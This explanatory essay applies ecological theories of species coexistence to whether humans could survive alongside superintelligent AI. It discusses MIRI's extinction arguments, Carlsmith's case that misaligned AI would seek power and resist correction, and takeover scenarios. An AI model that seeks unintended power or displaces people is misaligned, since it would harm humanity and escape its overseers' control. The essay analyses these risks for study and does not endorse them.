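# When weaker parties survive alongside powerful actors whose goals partly differ from theirs

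## What is being asked, and what counts as stable coexistence

Coexistence under unequal power means that a weaker party survives alongside a stronger one that could destroy or displace it and whose goals partly differ from its own. Ecologists study it among species that compete for food or space, and historians study it between empires and the small peoples on their borders. In this century it has also become a question about artificial intelligence, because the leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a person can do, and some researchers expect such systems to become far more capable than people.

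People disagree about what would happen to humans then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the technical side of the problem for two decades, expects them to die out, and its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares humans to the crabgrass on a construction site, which dies even though the builders bear it no ill will. Others answer that unequal parties with different goals live side by side all the time, and that people have never had a reason to exterminate most of the species they could. The crabgrass example fits both views, because the plants on the site die but the species is common and in no danger. The outcome must therefore depend on something about each case besides a large gap in power and a difference in goals.

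### The terms

A party counts as the stronger one if it could destroy or displace the other, provided it was willing to accept the harm and effort involved. It may not be willing, as when a farmer who could clear the wasps out of his barn decides that it isn't worth being stung. Partly divergent goals overlap in some respects and in others conflict or are unrelated. For example, a shepherd and his sheep both benefit from keeping wolves away, but their interests conflict when he sends lambs to slaughter.

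Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want or value. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines misaligned behaviour more precisely as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but not misaligned, since the error was not in its objectives. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. He calls a system fully aligned if it would never show misaligned behaviour on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it never does so on the inputs it actually receives.

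Neither standard requires the system to share its designers' values. A house-cleaning robot doesn't need a view on its owner's politics, and a system that shuts down or asks for guidance whenever something unforeseen happens could be fully aligned while sharing very few of its owner's aims. There seems to be a wide range of possibilities between perfect agreement and hostility, though some writers hold that in a powerful enough system, even slightly wrong values would end in catastrophe.

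A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly everything. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* applies this standard to all strategically important activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. As a lower bound, MIRI suggests picturing a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, each doing about two centuries of thinking a week. MIRI grants that experiments would not speed up nearly as much, but such a nation would plainly be the stronger party. A takeover happens when AI systems seize effectively all power against people's wishes. People could in principle survive a takeover, because the term describes only who is in charge afterwards.

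### Why agents with different goals may seek the same things

Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election both need to stay alive and to get money and allies. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, which writers on AI call instrumental convergence.

Carlsmith's report is a careful first-hand statement of the idea, though it dates from April 2021, before ChatGPT, and its examples come from systems that now look primitive. His claim concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to know what power over people would make possible. He argues that if such a system plans in pursuit of objectives that are wrong in some way, we should expect by default that it will seek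 power its designers did not intend on some inputs. The reason is almost true by definition. Power helps an agent achieve its objectives, and the more options an agent has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome it prefers.

Carlsmith takes the usual list of intermediate goals from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on earlier work by Steve Omohundro. An agent has reason to preserve itself, prevent changes to its goals, improve its own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. As a small example of acquiring resources, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, so neither team gained directly from the objects. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and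 the seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them.

The agents had no use for a ramp themselves, but they held it to keep their opponents from using it. A stronger party might take things from a weaker one for the same reason. The experiment doesn't show much beyond that. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much the agents planned, if at all, and that nobody was trying to train them not to grab things.

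Carlsmith also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. Suppose a system that runs an electrical grid has a flaw in its objectives, so that in certain storms it sends power to town A and none to town B. It might plan cleverly to do this without ever considering hacking into extra computers or resisting correction. Training could produce systems like this, since developers will penalise any grab for power that they can see. Carlsmith would consider it great news if this were easy, but he suspects it is "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand the world well enough to recognise that power would help, yet disregard that fact every time.

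Critics point out that many people plan ahead without seeking much power. Carlsmith replies that whether people pursue power depends on how much effort it takes. Hardly anyone devotes a life to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Another objection traces human ambition to an evolutionary history that AI systems will not share. Carlsmith replies that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on any similarity between AI systems and humans. He does concede a better version of the objection, that AI developers will be trying to remove power-seeking, whereas human evolution involved no such effort.

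If power-seeking depends on how much effort and resources it requires, then instrumental convergence gives the stronger party a reason to take what the weaker one has, but other reasons may outweigh it. Taking it might require too much effort or too many resources, or the weaker party might supply something if left in peace. MIRI is pessimistic largely because it thinks a superintelligence could do nearly everything with little effort. MIRI writes that a superintelligence with an easy way to get rid of all its rivals permanently would probably use it.

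### Four outcomes

People who argue about whether humans would "survive" often conflate four outcomes. The weaker party may go extinct. It may survive only for as long as the stronger party chooses to allow it. It may survive securely, because something firmer than the stronger party's current wishes protects it. Or it may flourish, keeping its freedom, resources and prospects.

A weaker party can be kept alive without being treated well, as farmed chickens show. The example comes from *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. People have no cheaper way to make eggs than to have hens lay them, so they keep hens in whatever conditions make eggs cheapest. Breeders have also changed the birds so much that some grow breasts too heavy to walk with. A stronger party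 that needs a certain kind of creature may have little use for the individuals alive today and may prefer an altered version.

The supplement concludes that for an AI to keep people "alive and well, it has to care about us at least a little". This depends heavily on the words "and well", since hens stay alive with very little care from anyone. The comparison with hens is strong evidence that usefulness alone won't make a weaker party flourish, but if anything it counts against the idea that usefulness can't keep one alive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that a superintelligence would find better sources of anything people could supply, and the comparison doesn't support that argument.

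How well a party lives and how safe its position is can vary separately, so flourishing is not simply the highest point on a single scale. A well-loved house cat, for example, lives comfortably but entirely at its owner's discretion.

Published probabilities have the same problem. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. These estimates aren't directly comparable with MIRI's figure, which is for extinction. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses "existential catastrophe" to mean a drastic loss in how good humanity's future could be. That might include a future in which everyone survived but people had permanently lost control of their affairs. His estimates also allow for the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070.

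Carlsmith briefly considers a middle case in which people can't dislodge a misaligned AI system and end up sharing power with it. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubts the arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power.

### What "stable" adds to "still alive"

Two species can share a meadow for years while one of them is slowly dying out, so ecologists have had to be precise about whether coexistence will last. Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, measures stable coexistence by the long-term rate at which each species recovers from low numbers. Where coexistence is unstable, diversity slowly declines. A single census can't distinguish stable from unstable coexistence, because every species is still present in both.

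There is no definition that all ecologists accept, as Clark, Hillebrand and Harpole (2019), in *Scale Both Confounds and Informs Characterization of Species Coexistence in Empirical Systems*, point out, but two tests are in common use. In a perturbation test, the researcher knocks a population down a little and watches whether it returns to where it would otherwise have been. The measure is a rate,

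$$r = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{\text{gap at time } t}{\text{gap at the start}}$$

where the gap is the distance between the population's actual size and the size it would have had if left alone. A negative rate means the gap is closing. If a population starts 20 animals short and is 5 short ten years later, the rate is about −0.14 a year. For a whole community, Clark and colleagues use the rate of whichever species is slowest to return.

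In an invasion test, the researcher reduces a species to very low numbers and checks whether it can grow back among its established competitors. A species can pass the first test but fail this one because some populations do worse when they are sparse, for instance because animals can't find mates, and shrink further below a certain threshold (ecologists call this an Allee effect). Such a population can sustain itself at full size but can't recover once something reduces it below that threshold. The same could be true of a human community that needs enough people to staff its hospitals or defend its borders.

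Clark and colleagues tried both tests on five simulated communities whose long-run fate they knew in advance. In one of them, the species spread and died at identical rates and none could push another out. But nothing helped a shrinking species recover, so chance alone would eventually remove one. The team concluded that no combination of measurements practical in the field is guaranteed to classify coexistence correctly, partly because the timescale that matters may be far longer than the study. A few decades of peace between unequal parties are therefore weak evidence that the peace is stable.

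Between peoples, or between people and AI, a setback might be a lost war, a famine or a ruinous bargain, and coexistence is stable if the weaker party tends to recover afterwards. The simplest ecological models keep each competitor's abilities fixed. But if the stronger party keeps inventing things, an arrangement that would recover from any shock today may not recover under next century's technology.

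### What might keep a weaker party alive

In the simplest case, the two parties need different things and so rarely get in each other's way. Otherwise, the weaker one may be useful enough that the stronger one would be worse off without it. It may be able to resist so well that an attacker would lose more than it gained. It may escape to somewhere the stronger party can't easily reach, or find a protector. The two may have an agreement that the stronger one would not gain by breaking. And the stronger party may care, at least somewhat, what happens to the weaker one.

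These causes can lead to different outcomes. A species that survives because it is useful may be kept in conditions like those of battery hens. A weaker party that survives because its needs differ from the stronger party's can live freely, but it may have no protection if the stronger party's needs change. Only care is directed at the weaker party's welfare, and a small amount of care may not improve that welfare much.

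### What animals and history can show about AI

Most of the evidence on these causes comes from other species and from the human past, so applying it to AI means arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that starts from ways in which two systems are known to be alike and infers that they are probably alike in another way too. This support varies in strength and never amounts to certainty. Easwaran, in a review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, adds that people tend to use such arguments in fields they don't yet understand well enough for anything stronger, which fairly describes our understanding of superintelligence.

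A good case can still show that a mechanism exists and when it fails. One can then check whether the same conditions hold for AI. This only works if the comparison identifies the mechanism correctly. For example, a common objection to the idea that advanced AI might trade with people is that people don't trade with ants, on the assumption that ants have nothing to offer, or nothing that people couldn't simply take. Grace (2023) thinks the real obstacle is that nobody can explain a job to an ant, whereas people and AI systems already talk to each other.

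Carlsmith is similarly wary of the popular argument that more intelligent AI could come to control humanity's fate, as humans now control the fate of chimpanzees. He finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will have at least some control over the AI systems they build.

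Comparisons of this kind cannot supply a probability. The share of species that died out after living alongside people depends on which species are counted. It is low if every beetle and every kind of plankton is included, and much higher if the count is limited to large, slow-breeding animals on islands that people settled. The record doesn't show which group people would belong to. MIRI also warns against relying on analogies, arguing that a machine with human-like intelligence is something new and that matching it to something familiar leads to mistakes. Its own case draws on crabgrass, horses and a chess program, and those examples are subject to the same warning as anyone else's.

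## Competition for the same resources

Most pairs of parties need some of the same things. Whether the weaker one survives depends on how much their needs overlap and how much better the stronger one is at getting what both need. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed a simple ecological model of this competition in the 1920s. It leaves out much that matters for people and AI, but it gives an exact condition for the weaker party's survival.

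### The Lotka-Volterra model

When a species lives alone, with few individuals and plenty of food, its population grows at some rate r per head. Each extra individual eats some of the food and slows growth for the rest. If each individual reduces the original rate by a fraction a, growth per head is r(1 − aN), where N is the number of individuals. Growth stops when N reaches 1/a, so with a = 0.01 the population levels off at 100.

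When a second species arrives, its members slow the first species' growth too. Call the weaker species 1 and the stronger species 2:

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1\,(1 - a_{11}N_1 - a_{12}N_2)$$

$$\frac{1}{N_2}\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2\,(1 - a_{22}N_2 - a_{21}N_1)$$

The first subscript marks the species affected and the second marks the species causing the effect, so $a_{12}$ measures how much each member of the stronger species slows the growth of the weaker one.

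Now suppose the weaker species has almost disappeared. The stronger one has the place to itself and settles at $1/a_{22}$. Putting that number into the first equation gives the rate at which the weaker species grows when rare:

$$R_1 = r_1\left(1 - \frac{a_{12}}{a_{22}}\right)$$

This is positive only if $a_{12}$ is smaller than $a_{22}$, meaning that each member of the stronger species limits its own species more than it limits the weaker one. If each member of the weaker species also limits its own species more than it limits the stronger one, both species can recover from low numbers and coexist stably.

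Chesson, whose definition of stable coexistence rests on this kind of recovery, splits the condition into niche overlap (ρ) and competitive ability (κ). Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, define them from the same four coefficients:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{a_{12}\,a_{21}}{a_{11}\,a_{22}}} \qquad\qquad \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} = \sqrt{\frac{a_{21}\,a_{22}}{a_{12}\,a_{11}}}$$

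Niche overlap compares the harm that the species do to each other with the harm that each does to itself. It is 0 if at least one of them has no effect on the other. The second formula has everything that species 2 suffers on top and everything that species 1 suffers underneath, so the ratio is high when species 1 copes well with competition. The two species coexist if

$$\rho < \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} < \frac{1}{\rho}$$

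The weaker species can survive only if the left-hand inequality holds, meaning that its competitive ability divided by the stronger species' exceeds the niche overlap. Its growth rate when rare is $r_1(1 - \rho\,\kappa_2/\kappa_1)$, which is positive only when the overlap, $\rho$, multiplied by the stronger species' advantage, $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$, is below 1.

For example, suppose each species levels off at 100 individuals when alone, $a_{12}$ is 0.008 and $a_{21}$ is 0.002. The overlap is then 0.4, and the weaker species has half the competitive ability of the stronger. The weaker species survives because 0.5 is more than 0.4, but it settles at about 24 individuals while the stronger settles at about 95. If $a_{12}$ rises to 0.012, the overlap rises to 0.49, the ratio of competitive abilities falls to 0.41, and the weaker species dies out.

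The larger the competitor's advantage, the smaller the overlap must be for the weaker party to survive. Against a competitor ten times better, the overlap must be below 0.1, and against one a thousand times better, below 0.001. Just below these limits, the weaker party survives in small numbers. With a tenfold disadvantage and an overlap of 0.09, it settles at about a tenth of the population it would have alone. If the overlap is about 0.05, it settles at half.

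Measured values are much less extreme. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) reviews a study of long-lived grassland plants in western North America, based on records of individual plants over 13 to 40 years. The average ratio of competitive abilities was 1.5, and the average overlap was 0.29, which would allow a ratio of about 3.4. In laboratory cultures of microscopic algae, the ratio was below 1.3 for all but one outlier, but the overlap was at least 0.65, and only about half the species looked able to coexist. Applying the condition to a thousandfold advantage extrapolates far beyond this evidence.

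### Why competitive ability differs from power

Competitive ability, in Chesson's sense, is how well one party does relative to another when the same things limit both, so a very powerful party can still be a poor competitor for a particular resource. A lion can kill a zebra, but it would starve on a zebra's diet. Similarly, being a thousand times better than people at mathematics would not by itself give an AI system a thousandfold advantage in the equations above.

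A competitor's advantage can be the ability to live on less. Under the ecologist David Tilman's R* rule, when species compete for one limiting resource, the species that can survive on the lowest level of it wins. Suppose a species grows at a rate cR − d, where R is the amount of food left in the environment, c is how well the species turns food into growth and d is its death rate. Its population holds steady when R equals d/c, a level ecologists call R*. Let R* be 2 units of food per litre for species A and 5 for species B. When B lives alone, it eats the food down to 5 units. Species A can still grow at that level, so if it arrives, its numbers rise until only 2 units are left. By then B's deaths outnumber its births, and B dies out even though A never attacked it.

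Two species competing for two resources can coexist only if each has the lower R* (the minimum resource level at which a species can persist) for one of them. One kind of alga might need very little nitrogen while another needs very little phosphorus. Experiments with plankton have mostly supported this rule. There are fewer tests with larger organisms, partly because it is hard to make only one resource scarce. The rule also assumes that individuals take resources in proportion to their size. A tall plant that shades a short one takes far more than its share of the light, and in such cases growing fast may matter more than being able to survive on little.

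In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause ran the classic experiments on competition for the same food. He grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, with fresh water every day and a constant supply of food. *P. caudatum* dominated at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered and drove it extinct. When Gause changed the food and water, *P. caudatum* survived. An early lead therefore did not guarantee survival, and the outcome depended on the conditions as well as the species.

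Gause never formulated the principle that complete competitors cannot coexist, but ecologists later named it after him. In nature, exclusion is less common than the principle suggests. Many plankton species live together in small patches of open sea, although they all depend on sunlight and a few minerals. Ecologists call this the paradox of the plankton, and they developed much of the later theory to explain it.

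### What helps a weaker competitor

Stabilising mechanisms reduce niche overlap, and equalising mechanisms bring competitive abilities closer together. *Species coexistence in a changing world* (Valladares, Bastias and colleagues, 2015) gives examples from plants. Plants overlap less when their roots reach different depths or they grow at different times of year. Height helps a plant where light is scarce, and dense roots help where the soil is poor, so these traits mostly affect competitive ability.

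Equalising competitors' abilities can't make coexistence stable on its own. If their niche overlap is 1, stable coexistence would require the ratio of their abilities to be both above and below 1, which is impossible. Equalising does mean that the weaker species needs less stabilising. Valladares and colleagues cite a drought experiment in central European grassland in which dry conditions weakened the dominant plants and rare species persisted.

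Changes in the environment can also harm the weaker species in two ways at once. Nitrogen and phosphorus pollution makes patches of ground more alike, which removes some separate niches, and it favours a few species that then outcompete the rest. So a weaker party that is safe now may not be safe after the environment changes, even if neither party has changed.

Variation over time can help a weaker competitor survive if good times for one species are bad times for the other. Barabás and colleagues imagine two birds that compete for nest sites. In a constant climate, the better competitor would take them all. But if one bird does well in wet seasons and the other in dry ones, each has a period when its rival does badly. Each also needs a way to carry its gains through the bad season, such as long-lived adults or, in plants, dormant seeds. Ecologists call this the storage effect. Among desert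 annual plants that germinate in different years, it raised each species' growth rate when rare by about 0.06 a year in the Chihuahuan Desert and 0.05 in the Sonoran. Wet and dry patches of land can have much the same effect.

Variation helps a weaker party only if it affects competitors differently. Storms and fires, for example, preserve diversity only if they create openings that suit some species more than others. Ecologists used to think it was enough for such disturbances to kill off some of the competition, and Barabás and colleagues count the refutation of this idea among the theory's main achievements. A weaker party is therefore no safer in an unstable world than in a stable one if its competitor does better in every season and every place.

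### An experiment with yeast and bacteria

It matters in practice whether overlap or competitive ability is more likely to end coexistence. Barber, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, studied this with baker's yeast and a bacterium from sourdough. They first mixed the two in 15 proportions, ranging from 99% bacteria to 99% yeast. After ten days, all the cultures had moved towards the same balance of about 48% bacteria.

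The team then kept 96 mixed cultures going for about 925 generations, along with 48 cultures of each species alone. At the end, 95 of the mixed cultures still contained both species. The bacteria that lived alone evolved quickly, and within 200 generations their populations were about 500 times as dense as at the start. But many of them did poorly when the team put them back with yeast, unlike bacteria that had evolved alongside it. The team tested three of the strains that had evolved alone, each in 28 mixtures. One survived 50 generations in only eight mixtures and another in only four, while the third survived in all 28 but declined on average.

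Across the pairings, differences in competitive ability accounted for 48% of the variation in how strongly the two species coexisted, while niche differences accounted for 8.5%. This fits the idea that a widening gap in ability can end coexistence even if the parties' needs have hardly changed.

The finding by Barber and colleagues has two limitations. They measured competitive ability by how dense each species became when grown alone, which is simpler than Chesson's definition and may miss what happens when the two species meet. The bacteria that lost out were the ones that had become much better at living alone. The original pair also barely competed, since each grew as well in liquid the other had already used as in fresh liquid. Overlap might have mattered more in a pair that started out competing for the same food.

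### Common misuses of the theory

Barabás and colleagues think highly of Chesson's theory but complain that people often use it to support claims that don't follow from it. One mistake is to assume that overlap and competitive ability can be changed separately. In the worked example above, changing a single coefficient changed both. Song and colleagues found that in models that specify what the species eat, changing one almost always changes the other, in a direction that depends on the details. A measure meant to reduce overlap could therefore widen the gap in ability enough to do harm.

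Competitive ability depends on who the competitors are, so it is not a fixed trait like body weight. Some groups of species compete in a circular way, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors but loses to paper.

Barabás and colleagues show that very similar species usually do not coexist easily. A smaller gap in ability needs less stabilising to offset it, but the stabilising effect shrinks faster than the gap does. If two species differ by a small amount δ in one trait, the gap in ability is proportional to δ, while the stabilising effect is proportional to δ². At a difference of 0.01, the stabilising effect is on the order of a hundredth of the gap, so the slightly worse species still loses.

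The simple condition also holds only for two species. In one of their examples, three species sit at equal distances along a scale, and each competes most strongly with its own kind. No species has an advantage, yet none can grow when rare, because the middle one can keep out either neighbour but can't get in when both are already there. Even with two species, the ability to grow from low numbers doesn't guarantee survival. In another of their models, a newcomer with a slight edge pushes the resident out and then goes extinct because it can't survive alone.

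Their most basic warning is that overlap and ability summarise growth rates but do not explain them. If someone reports that a weaker species survived because stabilising effects outweighed its disadvantage, we learn only that it could grow when rare. To explain why it could, we need to know what the two parties need and how they get it. Any number assigned to the overlap between people and AI has the same limit.

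### Neanderthals and modern humans

The closest application of these equations to the human case concerns the Neanderthals, who disappeared from Europe within about 5,000 years of modern humans arriving there. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture to the Lotka-Volterra model by giving each group a culture level, which could stand for the size or quality of its toolkit. In the model, larger populations innovate more, and a higher culture level allows the land to support more people. Because of this feedback, a group living alone can settle at either a large population with a high culture level or a small population with a low one.

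Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) describes a model in which a small group with a higher level of culture could displace a larger group with a lower level. The smaller group didn't need to be more intelligent, and Neanderthals and modern humans had brains of essentially the same size. The larger group's numbers did not protect it, because the smaller group's advantage increased as its population grew.

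In a follow-up, *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) model two groups that have identical learning abilities and birth rates and differ only in whether they start with a high or a low culture level. The low-level group can persist beside the other only if the strength of competition between them is below the ratio of the population the land can support at the low level to the population it can support at the high level. Because competition is equally strong in both directions, this is equivalent to Chesson's condition. If better tools tripled the number of people a valley could feed, the group without them would survive only if the strength of competition was below a third. Two groups at the same level could coexist at any strength below 1, provided each stayed large enough to keep its skills.

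Wakano and colleagues also model the groups spreading across a landscape. In this version, modern humans first arrive in a thin wave with few skilled toolmakers and live alongside the Neanderthals. A second wave, driven by the difference in culture, may follow and complete the replacement. The period of coexistence is long unless the overlap is extremely high. Neanderthals living then would have had centuries of evidence that they could coexist with modern humans, even if a second wave later replaced them.

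The evidence does not prove that competition killed the Neanderthals. Their niche does seem to have overlapped heavily with that of modern humans. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that the two groups exploited similar niches. But archaeologists disagree about whether modern humans had any substantial technological advantage. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, found that inbreeding, the difficulties of sparse populations and bad luck might have been enough to wipe out so small a population without competition. An earlier model by Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, made extinction look unavoidable, but it assumed from the start that both groups occupied the same niche, which comes close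 to assuming the conclusion.

The model by Gilpin and colleagues shows that a smaller group can drive an equally intelligent one to extinction through competition for the same resources alone. It leaves out interbreeding, which certainly happened, and the chance that Neanderthals learned from modern humans, which would have narrowed the cultural gap.

### What people and AI both need

Applying Chesson's condition to people and AI would require estimates of how much their needs overlap and of their relative abilities, and nobody has a good figure for either. Both use energy, land and materials such as copper and steel, and both do paid work. The same field could grow wheat for people or hold solar panels to power AI. People also need food, drinkable water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, none of which is useful to software itself. AI systems need advanced chips and a way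 to get rid of heat, and they could run in places where people couldn't live.

The number of resources that both parties use matters little, because they compete only for scarce ones. Campers and their campfire use the same oxygen without competing for it. At the moment, the supply of chips greatly limits the growth of AI but not the number of people, which suggests a low overlap. However, the condition concerns the stronger party at its full size, and today's overlap is weak evidence about the overlap at that point. If chips became plentiful, AI systems would keep expanding until something else ran short, and that could well be energy or land.

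It is also unclear who would compete better. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so people would do rather well if competition depended only on using little energy. But in a modern economy people mostly buy energy and land, and whoever can earn the most from each unit has the advantage. If a data centre could earn a thousand times as much from a hectare as a farmer could, its owner could outbid the farmer without anyone wishing the farmer harm.

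Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the overlap will be high because AI companies are deliberately building systems to do what people do. They therefore think invasive species are a better comparison than predators, which occupy different niches from their prey and depend on it for survival. In their view, a native species facing a much better competitor tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives. Field evidence is needed to establish how often introduced species have this effect.

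The argument is right about the companies' intentions, but it confuses two senses of "niche": doing the same job as someone and living on the same resources. A washing machine does a laundress's work without eating her food, but she is still in trouble if she used her wages to buy that food. This is how overlap in work could lead to overlap in what people need to live. How much trouble she is in depends on whether she has another source of income. People who own land or shares, or who receive a pension, could lose every job to AI and still eat, as long as others respected their claims.

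A common reply to worries about scarcity is that most energy and matter is not on Earth. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and a superintelligence could presumably build in space, where there are no people to compete with. If it used only resources in space, they would barely overlap with the ones people use, and even an enormous advantage in power would do people no harm.

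But in the model, abundant resources elsewhere are not enough to protect the weaker party. Its survival depends on the total pressure that the stronger party puts on shared resources. Outside supplies reduce that pressure only if the stronger party uses them instead of the shared ones. They can also increase it by supporting a larger population of the stronger party. Cats that are fed at home still catch birds, and a suburb has far more cats than its birds could feed. So the reply needs a reason why an AI with access to space would leave Earth alone, since one that was indifferent to people might use both.

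### Planning, bargaining and preferences

The organisms in these equations respond only to current crowding. A party that plans ahead could ration a shared resource before it ran out, which would help the weaker side. It could also get rid of a future competitor while there was still plenty for everyone. It is therefore unclear whether foresight would make the outcome better or worse for the weaker side than it is in the model.

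The model doesn't include bargaining either. Two neighbours need almost the same things, and one may be far better at earning money, but the other doesn't starve as a result. Property law stops the richer neighbour from taking the other's house, and trade may leave both better off. Arrangements like these can let a weaker party survive even when its needs overlap so much with a stronger party's that it would die out in the model, but someone or something has to uphold them.

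The model also assumes that each species expands until crowding by its own members stops it. Human populations often stop growing sooner. Birth rates in many rich countries are below the level that would keep the population steady, and lack of food is not the reason. An AI might likewise have goals that it could satisfy with a modest share of the available resources. If it stopped growing at a fraction s of its full size, the weaker party's growth rate when rare would become $r_1(1 - s\,\rho\,\kappa_2/\kappa_1)$. With a thousandfold advantage and an overlap of 0.1, s would have to be below 1% for this rate to be positive. For an AI that could otherwise use the Sun's whole output, 1% would still be about twenty million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

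## What drives weaker species to extinction in practice

People have carried plants and animals around the world for centuries, and at least 37,000 introduced species now have lasting populations outside their native range. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* classes over 3,500 of them, roughly one in ten, as invasive, meaning that they spread and harm native life. Their effects on native species are relevant here because Bengio and colleagues compare advanced AI to an invasive competitor.

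### Predators and competitors

In a 2008 study of islands, the ecologist Dov Sax and the marine biologist Steven Gaines found that introduced predators had wiped out many native animals, but that competition from introduced plants had driven few native plants extinct. The New York Times (2008) reported their figures for New Zealand, where 2,069 introduced plant species had naturalised, meaning that they spread without being planted. These species outnumbered the native ones, but only three native plant extinctions had been documented.

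Island animals have done much worse. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* (Matthews, Sayol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hawaii has lost about 70% of its native land birds and at least 65% of its land snail species. Rodrigues, in the Indian Ocean, has lost every reptile species found only there.

The pattern for plants also holds on the mainland. More than 4,000 introduced plant species have naturalised in North America, and Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, knew of no native species that had died out from competing with them. He concluded that newcomers are much more dangerous to species they eat or infect than to species at their own level of the food chain. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* supports this view. Introduced species are listed as a cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, and the evidence suggests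 that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive native species extinct.

One likely reason is that a predator with several kinds of prey can keep hunting a species that has become rare. Rats that live mostly on seeds will still eat the last eggs of a ground-nesting bird, and they don't starve when the bird is gone. By contrast, a plant that loses the best soil to a newcomer can often survive on rocky ground where the newcomer grows badly. Many island animals had also never met a mammal that hunted them and had nowhere to flee.

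The comparison with invasive species is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues expected the native species to end up in a diminished role, if it survived, and native plants have been diminished much more often than they have gone extinct. But most introduced plants are probably only modestly better competitors than the natives, if they are better at all. We can learn little from them about a gap in ability so wide that, under Chesson's condition, even a slight overlap in needs would be fatal. An AI system that wanted land or energy could also both compete with humans for it and kill them.

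### Extinction debt

Davis noted that the plant extinctions may also be missing because competition kills more slowly than predation. Ecologists say that a place has an extinction debt when conditions have already become too poor for some of its surviving species to last.

Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, studied this in Californian grassland, where invading plants reduce the natives' seed production and leave their remaining patches less connected. A simple model by the ecologist Richard Levins shows why this could kill a species slowly. Let p be the share of suitable patches that a species occupies. Local populations die out at a rate e, and seeds from occupied patches start new populations at a rate c:

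$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p\,(1-p) - e\,p$$

The species settles at a share 1 − e/c of its patches, where c is the colonization rate and e is the rate at which local populations die out, so it lasts only if c is greater than e. If e is 0.02 a year, so that a local population survives 50 years on average, and c is 0.05, the species occupies 60% of its patches. If an invader then cuts the supply of seeds and c drops to 0.015, the species can no longer persist. But it would still occupy about 21% of the patches after a century and 10% after two, so a botanist could find it without much trouble in either century.

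Gilbert and Levine estimated that extinction in the grasslands they studied could take hundreds of years. They concluded that many invasions are too recent for anyone to have seen their full effect. If they are right, many more extinctions could follow the three in New Zealand.

There is direct evidence of such extinction debts, but it concerns habitat loss rather than competition. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* covers 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of specialised, long-lived plant species in a remnant correlated more closely with the past landscape than with the present one, as one would expect if these plants were still dying out. Short-lived butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years.

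These delayed extinctions may not always happen. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* acknowledges that invaders' effects on native plants have sometimes weakened with time. The evidence so far can't settle whether competition rarely causes extinction or causes it slowly, because we would expect few extinctions in the first two centuries either way. A few centuries with few extinctions are therefore poor evidence of safety. A slow decline would at least give people time to notice and respond, which plants can't do.

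### What people have done to other species

People have a far greater advantage over other animals than any introduced weed has over its neighbours. In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, ranked changes in land and sea use as the main way people damage nature, followed by direct killing and harvesting, climate change, pollution and introduced species. Most of this harm is a by-product of farming, building and transport. Hunters and fishers kill animals deliberately, but they rarely want to wipe out the species.

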